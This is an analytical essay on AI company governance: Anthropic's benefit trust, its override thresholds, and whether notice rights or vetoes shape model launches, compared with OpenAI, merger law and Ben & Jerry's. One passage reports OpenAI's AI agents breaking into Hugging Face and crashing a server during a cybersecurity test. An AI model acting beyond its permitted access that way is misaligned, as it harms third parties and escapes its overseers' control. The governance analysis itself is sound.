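
The new share classes change who might override the Trust. Lichtenberg notes that the Class T share has no expiration date, and Libnanews reports that it has its own conditions for amendment. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, it could still lose its powers.

Suppose first that the override counted votes in the same way as an ordinary stockholder vote, and that a quarter of the company's stock is nonvoting Class N. That fraction seems plausible, because the company's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5% of the company in Class N, and Amazon and Google hold Class N shares too. The founders' own Class A shares would then add about 6.7 points to the founder share's 50.1%, for a total of 56.8% of the vote.

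| Threshold for an override | Points the founders would still need | Share of everyone else's Class A votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 9.9 | 23% |
| 75% | 18.2 | 42% |
| 85% | 28.2 | 65% |

Under the older 85% threshold, employees would need to supply about 7.2 billion Class A shares, more than 40% of the company's stock. That is very unlikely at a company that has raised $141 billion from outside investors. Even under the 75% threshold, they would need to supply more than a quarter of the stock. The chief executive would add a few more votes because two charities have irrevocably given him theirs (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). But if votes were counted this way, the founders would need large investors as well as employees.

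Mowshowitz's reading makes more sense if Class E stock counts separately. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that this employee stock votes on a narrow set of issues, which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections". If an override required the founder share and a majority of Class E, public investors' votes would not matter. But Libnanews reports that the founders need more than a majority among themselves for some decisions.

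Class E could also make the Trust safer. If the founders could otherwise override the Trust with investors' help, a separate employee vote would be one more obstacle. That depends on whether employee approval is required in addition to investor approval or replaces it. The voting rules are in the proposed charter, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 3.3. A drafter should take the threshold from there rather than use the older 75% and 85% figures.

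The employees are not a very independent check on the founders, because they work for them and lose their Class E shares if they leave for a competitor. Mowshowitz adds that each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so early employees with large holdings may have most of the votes. Those employees could be unusually committed to the mission or unusually loyal to the founders, and they might have to choose between the founders and the Trust in a dispute.

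### Is the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman raised this possibility in May 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had disclosed that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent but had not published the threshold for doing so. The public therefore could not rule out that a few investors could easily reach it and remove the trustees' powers as soon as the trustees did something expensive.

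The Charter partly answered the charge, because its thresholds were high and the board requirement would give the Trust considerable protection once it had elected most of the directors. Stein-Perlman thought it was slightly good news that there was nothing worse, but that the concerns still stood in some form. It was unclear who held the voting stock, and the Trust Agreement might give stockholders other ways to control the trustees, especially through their right to enforce the agreement.

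Anthropic replies that the override is a "failsafe" for an experiment. The trustees choose their own successors, so if they became incompetent or pursued a private cause, nobody else could ordinarily replace them. Fried and Reiter also see a case for an override. Anthropic's reply is reasonable, but a supermajority could also use the override to remove good trustees, because it doesn't have to prove that they did anything wrong.

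Calling the Trust "powerless" now seems too strong. It has elected directors, and the 2026 filing eases the fear of a takeover by commercial partners, because Amazon and Google hold stock that ordinarily has no vote. The 10% requirement also makes it hard for outside investors to harass the trustees with lawsuits. The founders are much better placed than those investors because they can enforce the Trust Agreement through the founder share. Lichtenberg points out that they would keep their say over that share even after giving away 98% of their stock.

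An override also affects trustees before anyone uses it. Trustees who believe that the founders and a few hundred employees could remove their powers may send a mild letter rather than publicly fight a launch. The founders also have reason to hold back, because a listed company could hardly remove its safety trustees' powers in private, and many customers and employees would want to know what the trustees had objected to.

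## Whether notice without a veto changes decisions

If notice without a veto changes decisions, it does so by influencing the managers who write the notice, the directors who hear the trustees' objection, and sometimes the public. There is little evidence from AI companies, and much of it comes from people who aren't neutral. There are better studies of mergers and of European workplaces, where governments gave similar rights to some people and not others, or took them away. These studies suggest that notice has a large effect when the body receiving it can act on it, but little when that body can only comment.

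### How notice could change a launch

An objection is easier for a company to act on if it comes early. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in three weeks and the trustees ask for one more test. If only the company and the trustees know the date, management just has to change an internal schedule. Once the company has promised the model to large customers, agreeing to the test means breaking those promises, and after the launch it means withdrawing a product that people use. Managers therefore have less reason to agree at each later stage, even though the trustees' argument is just as good.

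A notice requirement can also change a decision before the company sends the notice. A manager who has to write "we did not run the week-long attack test" may decide to run the test instead. The trustees then receive an unremarkable notice and raise no objection. This may be the most common benefit of a notice right, but it is very hard to observe because neither side has anything to report afterward. Counting the trustees' objections would therefore underestimate the right's effect.

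The notice also creates a record. If the model's filter fails in March, the January notice shows what the company knew about it, and no director who received the trustees' objection can claim that nobody raised the problem. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust, so the trustees have at least one regular place to comment in public. Dated notices would give them specific material for that commentary, within the limits of confidentiality.

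Finally, notice lets trustees use their other powers in time. Their powers to question the company and replace some of its directors are of little use against a launch they learn about from the news. This is probably the strongest argument for giving this Trust notice, and it is the one the merger studies test most directly.

### How it could fail

Notice may come after the company has already decided. In February 1997 the carmaker Renault announced that it would close its factory in Vilvoorde, Belgium, which employed about 3,100 people. The workers' representatives had a legal right to be informed and consulted first, but Renault consulted them only after the announcement. Courts in Belgium and France ruled that Renault had not consulted them properly. The company still ended production there that summer.

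A notice can also arrive early enough but say too little, particularly if the people who write it want the launch to go ahead. Notices can also become routine, and after twenty about harmless models, a busy trustee may skim the next one. Routine notices can still be useful if someone has the job of reading them. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies notified the US antitrust agencies of 3,152 planned mergers, and the agencies, which employ staff to read these notices, demanded further documents in only 47 cases.

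The worst failure is probably that notice looks like approval. When it appointed Ben Bernanke, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. A reader could easily assume that the trustees were content with any launch they knew about. If they had objected and lost, their confidentiality agreements might prevent them from saying so. The notice would then have made the launch look safer than if there had been no trustees. A drafter can reduce this risk by forbidding the company to present notice as approval and by letting the trustees say publicly that they do not endorse launches.

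These problems compound. Suppose the trustees receive ten notices a year and one of the ten models has a serious problem. Suppose also that the notice reveals the problem half the time, the trustees spot it in half of those cases, and the company gives way to a third of their objections. Objections would then change one launch every 12 years, or one every six years if the company gave way twice as often. These figures are invented, and they leave out the tests that managers run to avoid embarrassment. But they show why a notice right could be worth having even if several years pass without a visible result, and why a drafter should work on the contents of the notice as well as its timing.

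### The launch of ChatGPT

The best-known case of missing notice in AI is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). She gave the same account in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Daily Journal). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release with no board communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

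Neither witness is neutral. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Still, their accounts agree, and OpenAI's published replies mostly don't address them. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. In a fuller reply, Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The review concluded that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with product safety or the pace of development, according to The Decoder. That may explain why the board dismissed Altman, but it doesn't show whether the directors knew about ChatGPT beforehand. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection.

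OpenAI's better defense is that hardly anyone expected the launch to matter. The company presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use closely related models for months. A manager could honestly have thought that the launch didn't need to go to the board. This is a reason for drafters not to let the company decide which launches are "major". A trigger that required a record test score might have missed ChatGPT too, because the main change was that anyone could use it for free through a simple chat window, and the model itself was not a large advance on its relatives.

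OpenAI's board had much more power than Anthropic's trustees have. It could have ordered the company to wait, but directors who didn't know about the launch had no occasion to use that power. Some directors certainly knew, because three executives, including Altman, sat on the board. The outside directors apparently heard nothing from them, so Anthropic's trustees may not hear about launches from friendly directors either.

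Nobody knows what the outside directors would have done with a week's notice of ChatGPT's launch. They might have asked for more testing, or agreed that a research preview was harmless. But the secrecy did do harm later. Toner has described the launch as one example of a pattern that left the directors unable to believe what Altman told them, and they dismissed him a year after it. Employees threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. An earlier dispute over one product might have been easier to settle.

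A company that gives notice can still give false reassurance. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. She said that this was incorrect and that she did not believe Altman was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati worked inside the company and could check with the lawyers. A part-time trustee who read "legal has approved the release process" in a notice would probably not have questioned it. Trustees should therefore ask for the approval itself, with the name of the person who gave it.

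### What the trustees may have done about Mythos

Anthropic provides the closest thing to a success story. Its trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The claim rests on an unnamed source, and "encouraged" could describe several different events. The trustees might have talked management out of a general release, agreed to a limited release that management had already proposed, or supported one group of executives against another. They would clearly have changed the outcome only in the first case, though they might have in the third.

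There were also commercial reasons to limit the release. Nolan (2026) notes in Fortune that some customers might pay extra for the model's abilities and that, by early estimates, Anthropic would charge participants roughly five times as much as for Opus. Anthropic had promised to cover the first $100 million of participants' costs, so the release wasn't immediately profitable, but it brought the company closer to large corporate customers who care about security. OpenAI, which was not advised by Anthropic's trustees, was reportedly planning a similar limited release for a cybersecurity product, so the trustees' advice may not have been necessary for Anthropic to limit its release.

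The trustees would have had time to influence the company if they learned of the model when internal use began in February, before it had promised anything to outsiders. If they did persuade it, the effect was substantial. Customers in general could not buy a model that Anthropic described as stronger than all its earlier general releases until Fable 5 came out in June. Two months is a long time for defenders trying to fix security holes before attackers can use a similar model to find them.

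Anthropic also held back a model before it had any trustees. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Dario Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release the first version of Claude and to continue testing it internally, because he wanted to avoid starting a race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. TIME estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic didn't set up the Trust until the following year, so the Trust can't have caused this delay and isn't necessarily the cause of later ones.

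### The November 2026 pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says the company postponed the launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects. Trustees with notice of launches might hope to influence decisions like this pause.

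There is no public evidence that the trustees influenced these decisions. Scripps News, Entrepreneur and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, attribute the decisions to Amodei or the company, and none mentions the Trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the steps voluntary and unilateral. The trustees may have given private advice that nobody has reported, but that is possible for any decision the company makes, so it isn't evidence that the notice right works.

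Another outside body, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, could have had some influence. A few weeks before the announcement, after examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR couldn't order Anthropic to slow down, but it could publish its findings. However, Amodei had already called for an industry slowdown in September and said that no specific safety concern was behind the training delay, so the timing is at most weak evidence that METR influenced the decision.

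OpenAI provides a clearer case of people changing a launch they had no formal power to forbid. The company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Researchers don't normally have a veto over releases, but they know the model well, work in the building, and would be hard to replace. Part-time trustees with a written summary have none of these advantages, so the case is better evidence for the value of detailed knowledge than for the value of notice.

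### Mergers that companies no longer had to report

Merger law offers a much better test, because the US government once removed a notice requirement from thousands of deals without changing the rest of the law. In February 2001, an amendment to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act raised the main size threshold for notifying the antitrust agencies from $15 million to $50 million. Reported mergers fell from 4,926 in the 2000 fiscal year to 1,187 in 2002, partly because the merger boom of the 1990s had ended. A $30 million merger that harmed competition was still illegal, and the agencies could still investigate it and sue, but the companies no longer had to notify them.

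In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. He also compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with other mergers. If the economy had simply slowed down, all these groups should have changed in roughly similar ways.

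Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while investigations of larger mergers had no comparable drop. Newly exempt mergers between companies in the same industry rose sharply. It seems that the agencies rarely found small mergers on their own, and that companies noticed this and attempted deals they would previously have avoided. The old notice requirement had therefore been deterring some mergers before the agencies took any action.

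The study's evidence is limited because two companies with the same industry code may not compete, and the rise in mergers doesn't by itself show that customers were worse off. Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), partly addresses these limits. When companies had to report purchases that would have left patients with little local choice, regulators often stopped them, but they hardly ever did so when the purchases were exempt. After exempt purchases of this kind, more patients went to the hospital and fewer survived.

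Companies also work to avoid giving notice. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the size threshold for notice. The contracts for these deals tended to give the parties more room to set a low stated price. A lab could similarly keep a model just under a threshold based on test scores or training compute, so trustees should look closely at any model that falls just short of one.

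These results are encouraging for a notice right without a veto, because the antitrust agencies don't have a true veto either. If they object to a merger and the companies won't abandon it, the agencies have to persuade a judge to block it. But companies know that the agencies do sue, and that a lawsuit can delay a merger for months and sometimes stop it. The amendment also removed the notice and the waiting period together, so Wollmann's study can't show how much notice alone would have achieved. This is another reason for a trust to ask for both notice and a waiting period.

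Companies respond to merger notice because a lawsuit may follow it. The closest equivalent for Anthropic's Trust is its power to replace directors. If managers came to believe that the trustees would never use this power, they would have little reason to change a plan before giving the trustees notice of it.

### Workers with a right to be heard

European workers' rights to information and consultation are closer to what the Trust has. In many countries, employers must tell workers' representatives about major plans and discuss the plans with them, but can then go ahead without their agreement. Economists have measured the effects by comparing companies that a new law covered with similar companies that it did not.

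The most relevant study is *Voice at Work* (2021) by Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer. In 1991 Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on the board or on an advisory council. The law's main purpose was to improve communication between workers and managers, and the representatives could not outvote the other members. The three economists compared companies of that size with smaller ones, before and after the law took effect.

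The right slightly raised productivity and companies' chances of survival, which fits the idea that managers make somewhat better decisions when they hear from people who know the work. It did not make workers less likely to quit, and it improved their pay, health and job security a little at most. In 2008 Finland extended another set of information and consultation rights to smaller companies, with similarly small effects.

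Seats on the board don't seem to help much either if they are too few to win a vote. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining, studies a German reform. Workers had been entitled to a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of stock corporations. Germany abolished this rule for small corporations founded after August 1994 and kept it for older ones, so the economists could compare companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change. Worker representation had no detectable effect on wages. If anything, the companies that had it invested more. The representatives received the board's papers and could speak and vote at its meetings, which is much more than advance notice, but the shareholders' directors could always outvote them.

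In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence and found that codetermination had either no effect or small positive effects. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority, which would suggest that a trust with only a right to notice would have little influence. Another is that workers in these countries already had informal ways to be heard, so the legal right added little. Something similar may be true at Anthropic. If its trustees already attend board meetings and hear about new models there, a formal right to notice would change very little this year, but it would matter more if relations broke down and the trustees were no longer invited.

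These studies could also miss the kind of benefit a trust cares about most. Average wages and resignation rates reflect thousands of ordinary decisions, while a trust might need to change one launch in ten years. If the Finnish representatives had prevented a single disastrous decision at one company, the averages would barely have changed. Workers and managers also often want different things, and better information won't settle a dispute over pay. A disagreement about whether a safety test was good enough may be easier to resolve by discussion, but perhaps not when someone stands to gain or lose a lot of money, as is usually the case around a model launch.

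The studies therefore make it hard to believe that a company will behave very differently just because it has to listen, though they don't show that consultation is useless. Some consultation rights are more strongly enforced. A German employer with a works council, an elected body that represents the staff, must notify the council and give its reasons before dismissing anyone. The council has a week to respond to an ordinary dismissal and usually can't prevent it, but the dismissal is void if the employer skips this step. Employers therefore have a strong reason to inform the council properly, even when they expect to ignore its advice. The closest equivalent for a trust would be a clause requiring the company to take offline any model it launched without notifying the trust.

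## When a veto works better than notice, and when it works worse

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can order the company not to release a model. Anthropic's trustees have a right to notice but, as far as outsiders know, can't block a release. Because the two companies sell similar products to similar customers, they offer the best available comparison between a veto and notice, although both arrangements are young. Ben & Jerry's has the longest record of the three. Its independent directors could block some decisions for two decades before the arrangement broke down in public.

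### Who can block what at OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, resisted, and OpenAI gave up that part of the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. At that point the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

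The Foundation holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint and remove every director of the company. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove directors too, but no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. Fried and Reiter doubt that this shareholder power matters much, because the Foundation could immediately fill the empty seats with people it likes.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or create new stock that votes on directors. It also needs approval for charter and bylaw changes that single out the Foundation's stock for harm, including changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Similar wording preserved the preferred stockholders' vote in the Avatex case.

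The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures for a launch, up to halting it, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The veto over mergers is in the company's charter, but the committee's power over launches seems to rest on a resolution of the nonprofit's board and a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell what happens if the committee does nothing. The model stays off the market if every release needs the committee's approval. But if the committee can only order a halt, the launch goes ahead unless the committee acts, so it needs timely notice as much as Anthropic's trustees do.

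The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information that the directors regularly get. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors always balance the two. Under the California memorandum, every decision of the committee also counts as a safety and security issue, so a director could hardly resist a halt by calling it a commercial matter.

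The attorneys general also have notice rights, but not over launches. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in the rights of its own stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give notice, with no fixed period, before any material change to the safety committee's authority. This last requirement protects the veto, because the Foundation's board can't agree to weaken its committee without first telling California.

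The table compares the Foundation's rights with those of Anthropic's Trust under the Charter as it stood before the stock market listing.

| Action | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a model | Its committee can halt the release | Notice, according to the press; no known Charter right |
| Merging or selling the company | Written approval | Probably five days' notice |
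| Changing the public benefit purpose | Written approval | No notice |
| Changing the size of the board | No listed veto, but it appoints every director | Consent, with one exception |

One of Fried and Reiter's tables lists the Trust as having a veto over changes of purpose. This is probably a mistake, because their text and their citations to the Charter contradict it.

The Trust had a clearer veto over board size than over any other action. The veto didn't cover enlargements in which the Trust elected at least half of the new directors. When the board grew from five to seven, the Trust went from three seats to four, so the exception applied. Such an enlargement can't cost the Trust its majority, because the other side never gains more seats than the Trust does.

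Anthropic had also been willing to let investors block some decisions. Before the listing, decisions named in an unpublished agreement with investors could require the vote of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of the board. On a seven-member board, 61% requires five votes, so the Trust's four directors could not have made those decisions alone.

### What OpenAI's committee has done so far

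When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He also said that its questions and requests for data had delayed models many other times, and that the company had not pushed back.

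Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the models and reasons remain secret. His account is still better evidence than anyone has produced for Anthropic's notice right. Anthropic's trustees can ask the same questions that led to the informal delays, but a company has much more reason to answer them properly when the people asking can stop the launch.

The events of summer 2026 make the committee look weaker. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that had criticized the restructuring, describes the missed warnings. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. Nobody outside OpenAI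 knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in.

A veto over releases would not have helped, because the models did the damage before they were released. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it may have had enough authority but too little information. Its members are part-time directors, and the review found no sign that they have their own staff for overseeing the company. As of September, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director by late October.

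### Why a launch may need a veto

Notice works well when managers have overlooked a risk, but much less well when they know about the risk and have decided to accept it.

Suppose that two more weeks of testing would cost a company $300 million in lost sales and would remove a 1% chance that its new model causes $100 billion of harm. The company would lose only $10 billion of that, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the rest would fall on other people. Its expected loss from launching now is $100 million, so waiting looks like a bad deal for the company. The expected loss for everyone together is $1 billion, so waiting is clearly worth it overall. Trustees who only receive notice could explain this, but they would still be asking managers to give up $200 million for the benefit of strangers. A veto would let the trustees delay the launch without persuading the managers.

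The case for a veto is stronger still because the company can release a safe model two weeks after the trustees block it, but nobody can undo an attack or recover published weights if they fail to block a dangerous one. Commercial pressure also peaks just before a launch, so a late warning reaches managers when they least want to act on it.

Some of that pressure comes from inside the company. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to pollute. Each small stockholder knows that one sale won't change the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Boards expect this and pollute first, to keep the stock price up and deter the bidder.

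*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that both companies guarded against the wrong people. They limited ordinary stockholders' power over the board but gave valuable stakes to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any stockholder, and they can cripple the company by leaving. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell stock at a price valuing the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An engineer waiting for the next sale has a financial reason to dislike a delayed launch.

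The argument supports giving a veto to someone outside the company, since managers who agree with the trustees still have to keep their engineers. It also shows the limits of a veto, because superstakeholders can threaten to leave no matter who holds the formal power. The chapter suggests paying employees partly in stock that depends on safety results, with an outside body like Anthropic's Trust judging those results. But safety is hard to measure, and a danger may not show up until years after the stock has paid out. The chapter ends by advising citizens who take the risks seriously not to leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

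### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter worry about the people who hold the veto. OpenAI's Foundation directors choose their own successors, and investors can't replace them. Nobody can reward them for good decisions either, because benefit to humanity, unlike profit, has no accepted measure. Most critics expect such directors to do too little and give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter also see what they call "Ben & Jerry's risk", the possibility that such directors do too much and harm both the investors and the mission.

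They add that a guardian at one or two companies may achieve little for society anyway, because competitors will take up whatever those companies abandon. This objection applies less to a two-week delay for testing than to a permanent refusal, since the company can still sell the model afterward.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that ever combined investors with guardians of this kind (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), and the first two had public crises. Three companies are too few to show how often such arrangements fail, so the details of the two crises matter more than the count. Fried is also not a complete outsider, because he gave expert evidence in private arbitration related to one of them.

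### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli license

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, but the board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

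The arrangement held for about 20 years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the directors, they objected that this would betray the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, not to renew the Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors opposed sales in the West Bank. Israeli law prevented the licensee from refusing to sell there while selling in Israel, so leaving the West Bank would probably have meant leaving Israel too. Unilever wanted to stay, and its chief executive at Ben & Jerry's added a sentence to the announcement promising to remain in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors publicly disowned the sentence.

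At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, but it had also just published disappointing results, so the dispute can't explain all of the fall. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank, so the directors had helped bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They sued Unilever twice, and in 2025 it spun off its ice cream business. The new parent company imposed term limits that removed the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned.

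Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, so the directors were trying to end an existing business rather than veto a product launch. Refusing to renew the license resembled a veto, since the licensee needed the company's consent. But Unilever controlled enough of the business to get around the refusal, and it disagreed with the directors about whether the social mission covered the matter. The lesson for a drafter is to define the scope of a veto narrowly and check whether the company can reach the same result by another route. The Waterbury factory is a better example of a veto, and in that case the directors apparently got what they wanted without a public fight.

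### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion, learned of the decision minutes beforehand. On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman. By Monday, about 700 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Altman was back in charge on Wednesday, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

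Fried and Reiter see the same two failures here. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes. When an executive told them that their duty could not be to let the company die, one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Afterward, Altman stayed, while people who worried more about safety left, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

The charge needs some qualification. The investors had a very bad weekend but suffered no lasting loss. By October 2025 the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. The effect on safety is hard to judge. Fried and Reiter count the departure of Mira Murati, the technology chief, as a loss for safety, but she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. They also acknowledge that the directors may have had other reasons for dismissing him.

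Disputes about launches contributed to Altman's dismissal, but the board was deciding whether it could trust him, and no launch was awaiting its approval. The board had not known about ChatGPT in advance. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. But Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

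The crisis is therefore better evidence about the power to replace leaders, which Anthropic's Trust has in a limited form, than about a launch veto. If anything, it supports giving guardians a weaker power. Employees who would quit over the loss of their chief executive might well accept a two-week delay, and Kolter's account of delays without pushback supports this. The superstakeholders would be a bigger obstacle if the committee tried to block a flagship model for six months.

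Fried and Reiter's remedy is an override like Anthropic's. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says he expects guardians to back off when investors strongly object. That would have protected Unilever, but it would also discourage guardians from blocking a profitable but dangerous launch.

### Between notice and a veto

Some designs give the trustees more than notice while leaving them less power to do harm than an unlimited veto would.

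A waiting period is the simplest option. California's 21-day right is a useful model, even though it covers corporate changes rather than launches. The period doesn't start until the notice includes all material facts, and the Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. If the Foundation sent one at 5:30 p.m. on Friday, January 8, 2027, the 21 days would run from Monday, January 11, to February 1. If the Foundation didn't disclose a material fact until January 20, the period would run from then to February 10.

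A waiting period lets trustees act before a launch becomes irreversible, but it also delays some safe launches, and the company can still ignore the trustees once the period ends. The Attorney General can go to court to protect a charity's purpose, so the company has to take the 21-day period seriously. Trustees without comparable power would benefit less from such a period.

A suspensive veto stops a decision until another body overrides the veto. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent. In a company, the trustees' written objection could stop a launch until the board voted to go ahead and published its reasons. This addresses the complaint that companies can ignore an objection, because the directors would have to defend the launch under their own names. It also addresses much of Fried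 and Reiter's complaint, because the board could overrule the trustees.

The strength of a suspensive veto depends heavily on how many votes an override takes. On Anthropic's present board, the three directors elected by the stockholders and the seventh director could form a simple majority of four. If an override took five votes, it would need the support of at least one of the three directors whom the Trust alone chooses. Those three could then block the launch for as long as they agreed, which would in practice make the veto a full one. If a simple majority were enough, a board that supported the launch could override the objection the next morning, so the clause should also set a minimum delay of perhaps a week.

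Publishing the board's reasons is also risky, because they could show attackers where a model is weak or move the stock price. The board could give the trustees its full reasons and publish a version without the technical details, but the public version should at least include what the trustees objected to and how each director voted.

A veto limited to defined risk findings would let the company launch most models freely, but require the trustees' consent if tests showed, for example, that a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon and the planned safeguards had failed. Anthropic's policy already gives the Trust an approval right over one narrow kind of risk report. A defined veto prevents trustees from taking up causes that nobody expected, as Unilever thought the Ben & Jerry's directors had done. It also doesn't delay the launch of harmless models.

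The weakness is that someone has to define the dangers in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, had no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, though the company planned to write them before any model got that far. Not For Private Gain points out that in 2026 OpenAI classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before updating the framework. A veto that applied only when a model failed the framework's safeguards could not have been used, because there were no safeguards at that level to fail. This may be why OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the thresholds permit it.

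If the trustees object to a launch, the designs lead to these results:

| Design | A worrying result that no definition covers | A defined risk finding |
|---|---|---|
| 21-day waiting period | Launch after 21 days | Launch after 21 days |
| Suspensive veto | Launch if the board overrides and gives reasons | Launch if the board overrides and gives reasons |
| Veto over defined findings | Launch on schedule | No launch until the trustees agree |
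| Full veto | No launch until the trustees agree | No launch until the trustees agree |

For part-time trustees, the best combination is probably a veto triggered by defined findings and a suspensive veto over everything else, with a waiting period long enough for them to decide which to use. A company that refuses the suspensive veto might still accept the waiting period and the veto triggered by findings. Like a risk trigger for notice, that veto should also apply when the company has not ruled out a danger. An outside evaluator should be able to make the finding, because otherwise the company would control whether the trustees could use this veto.
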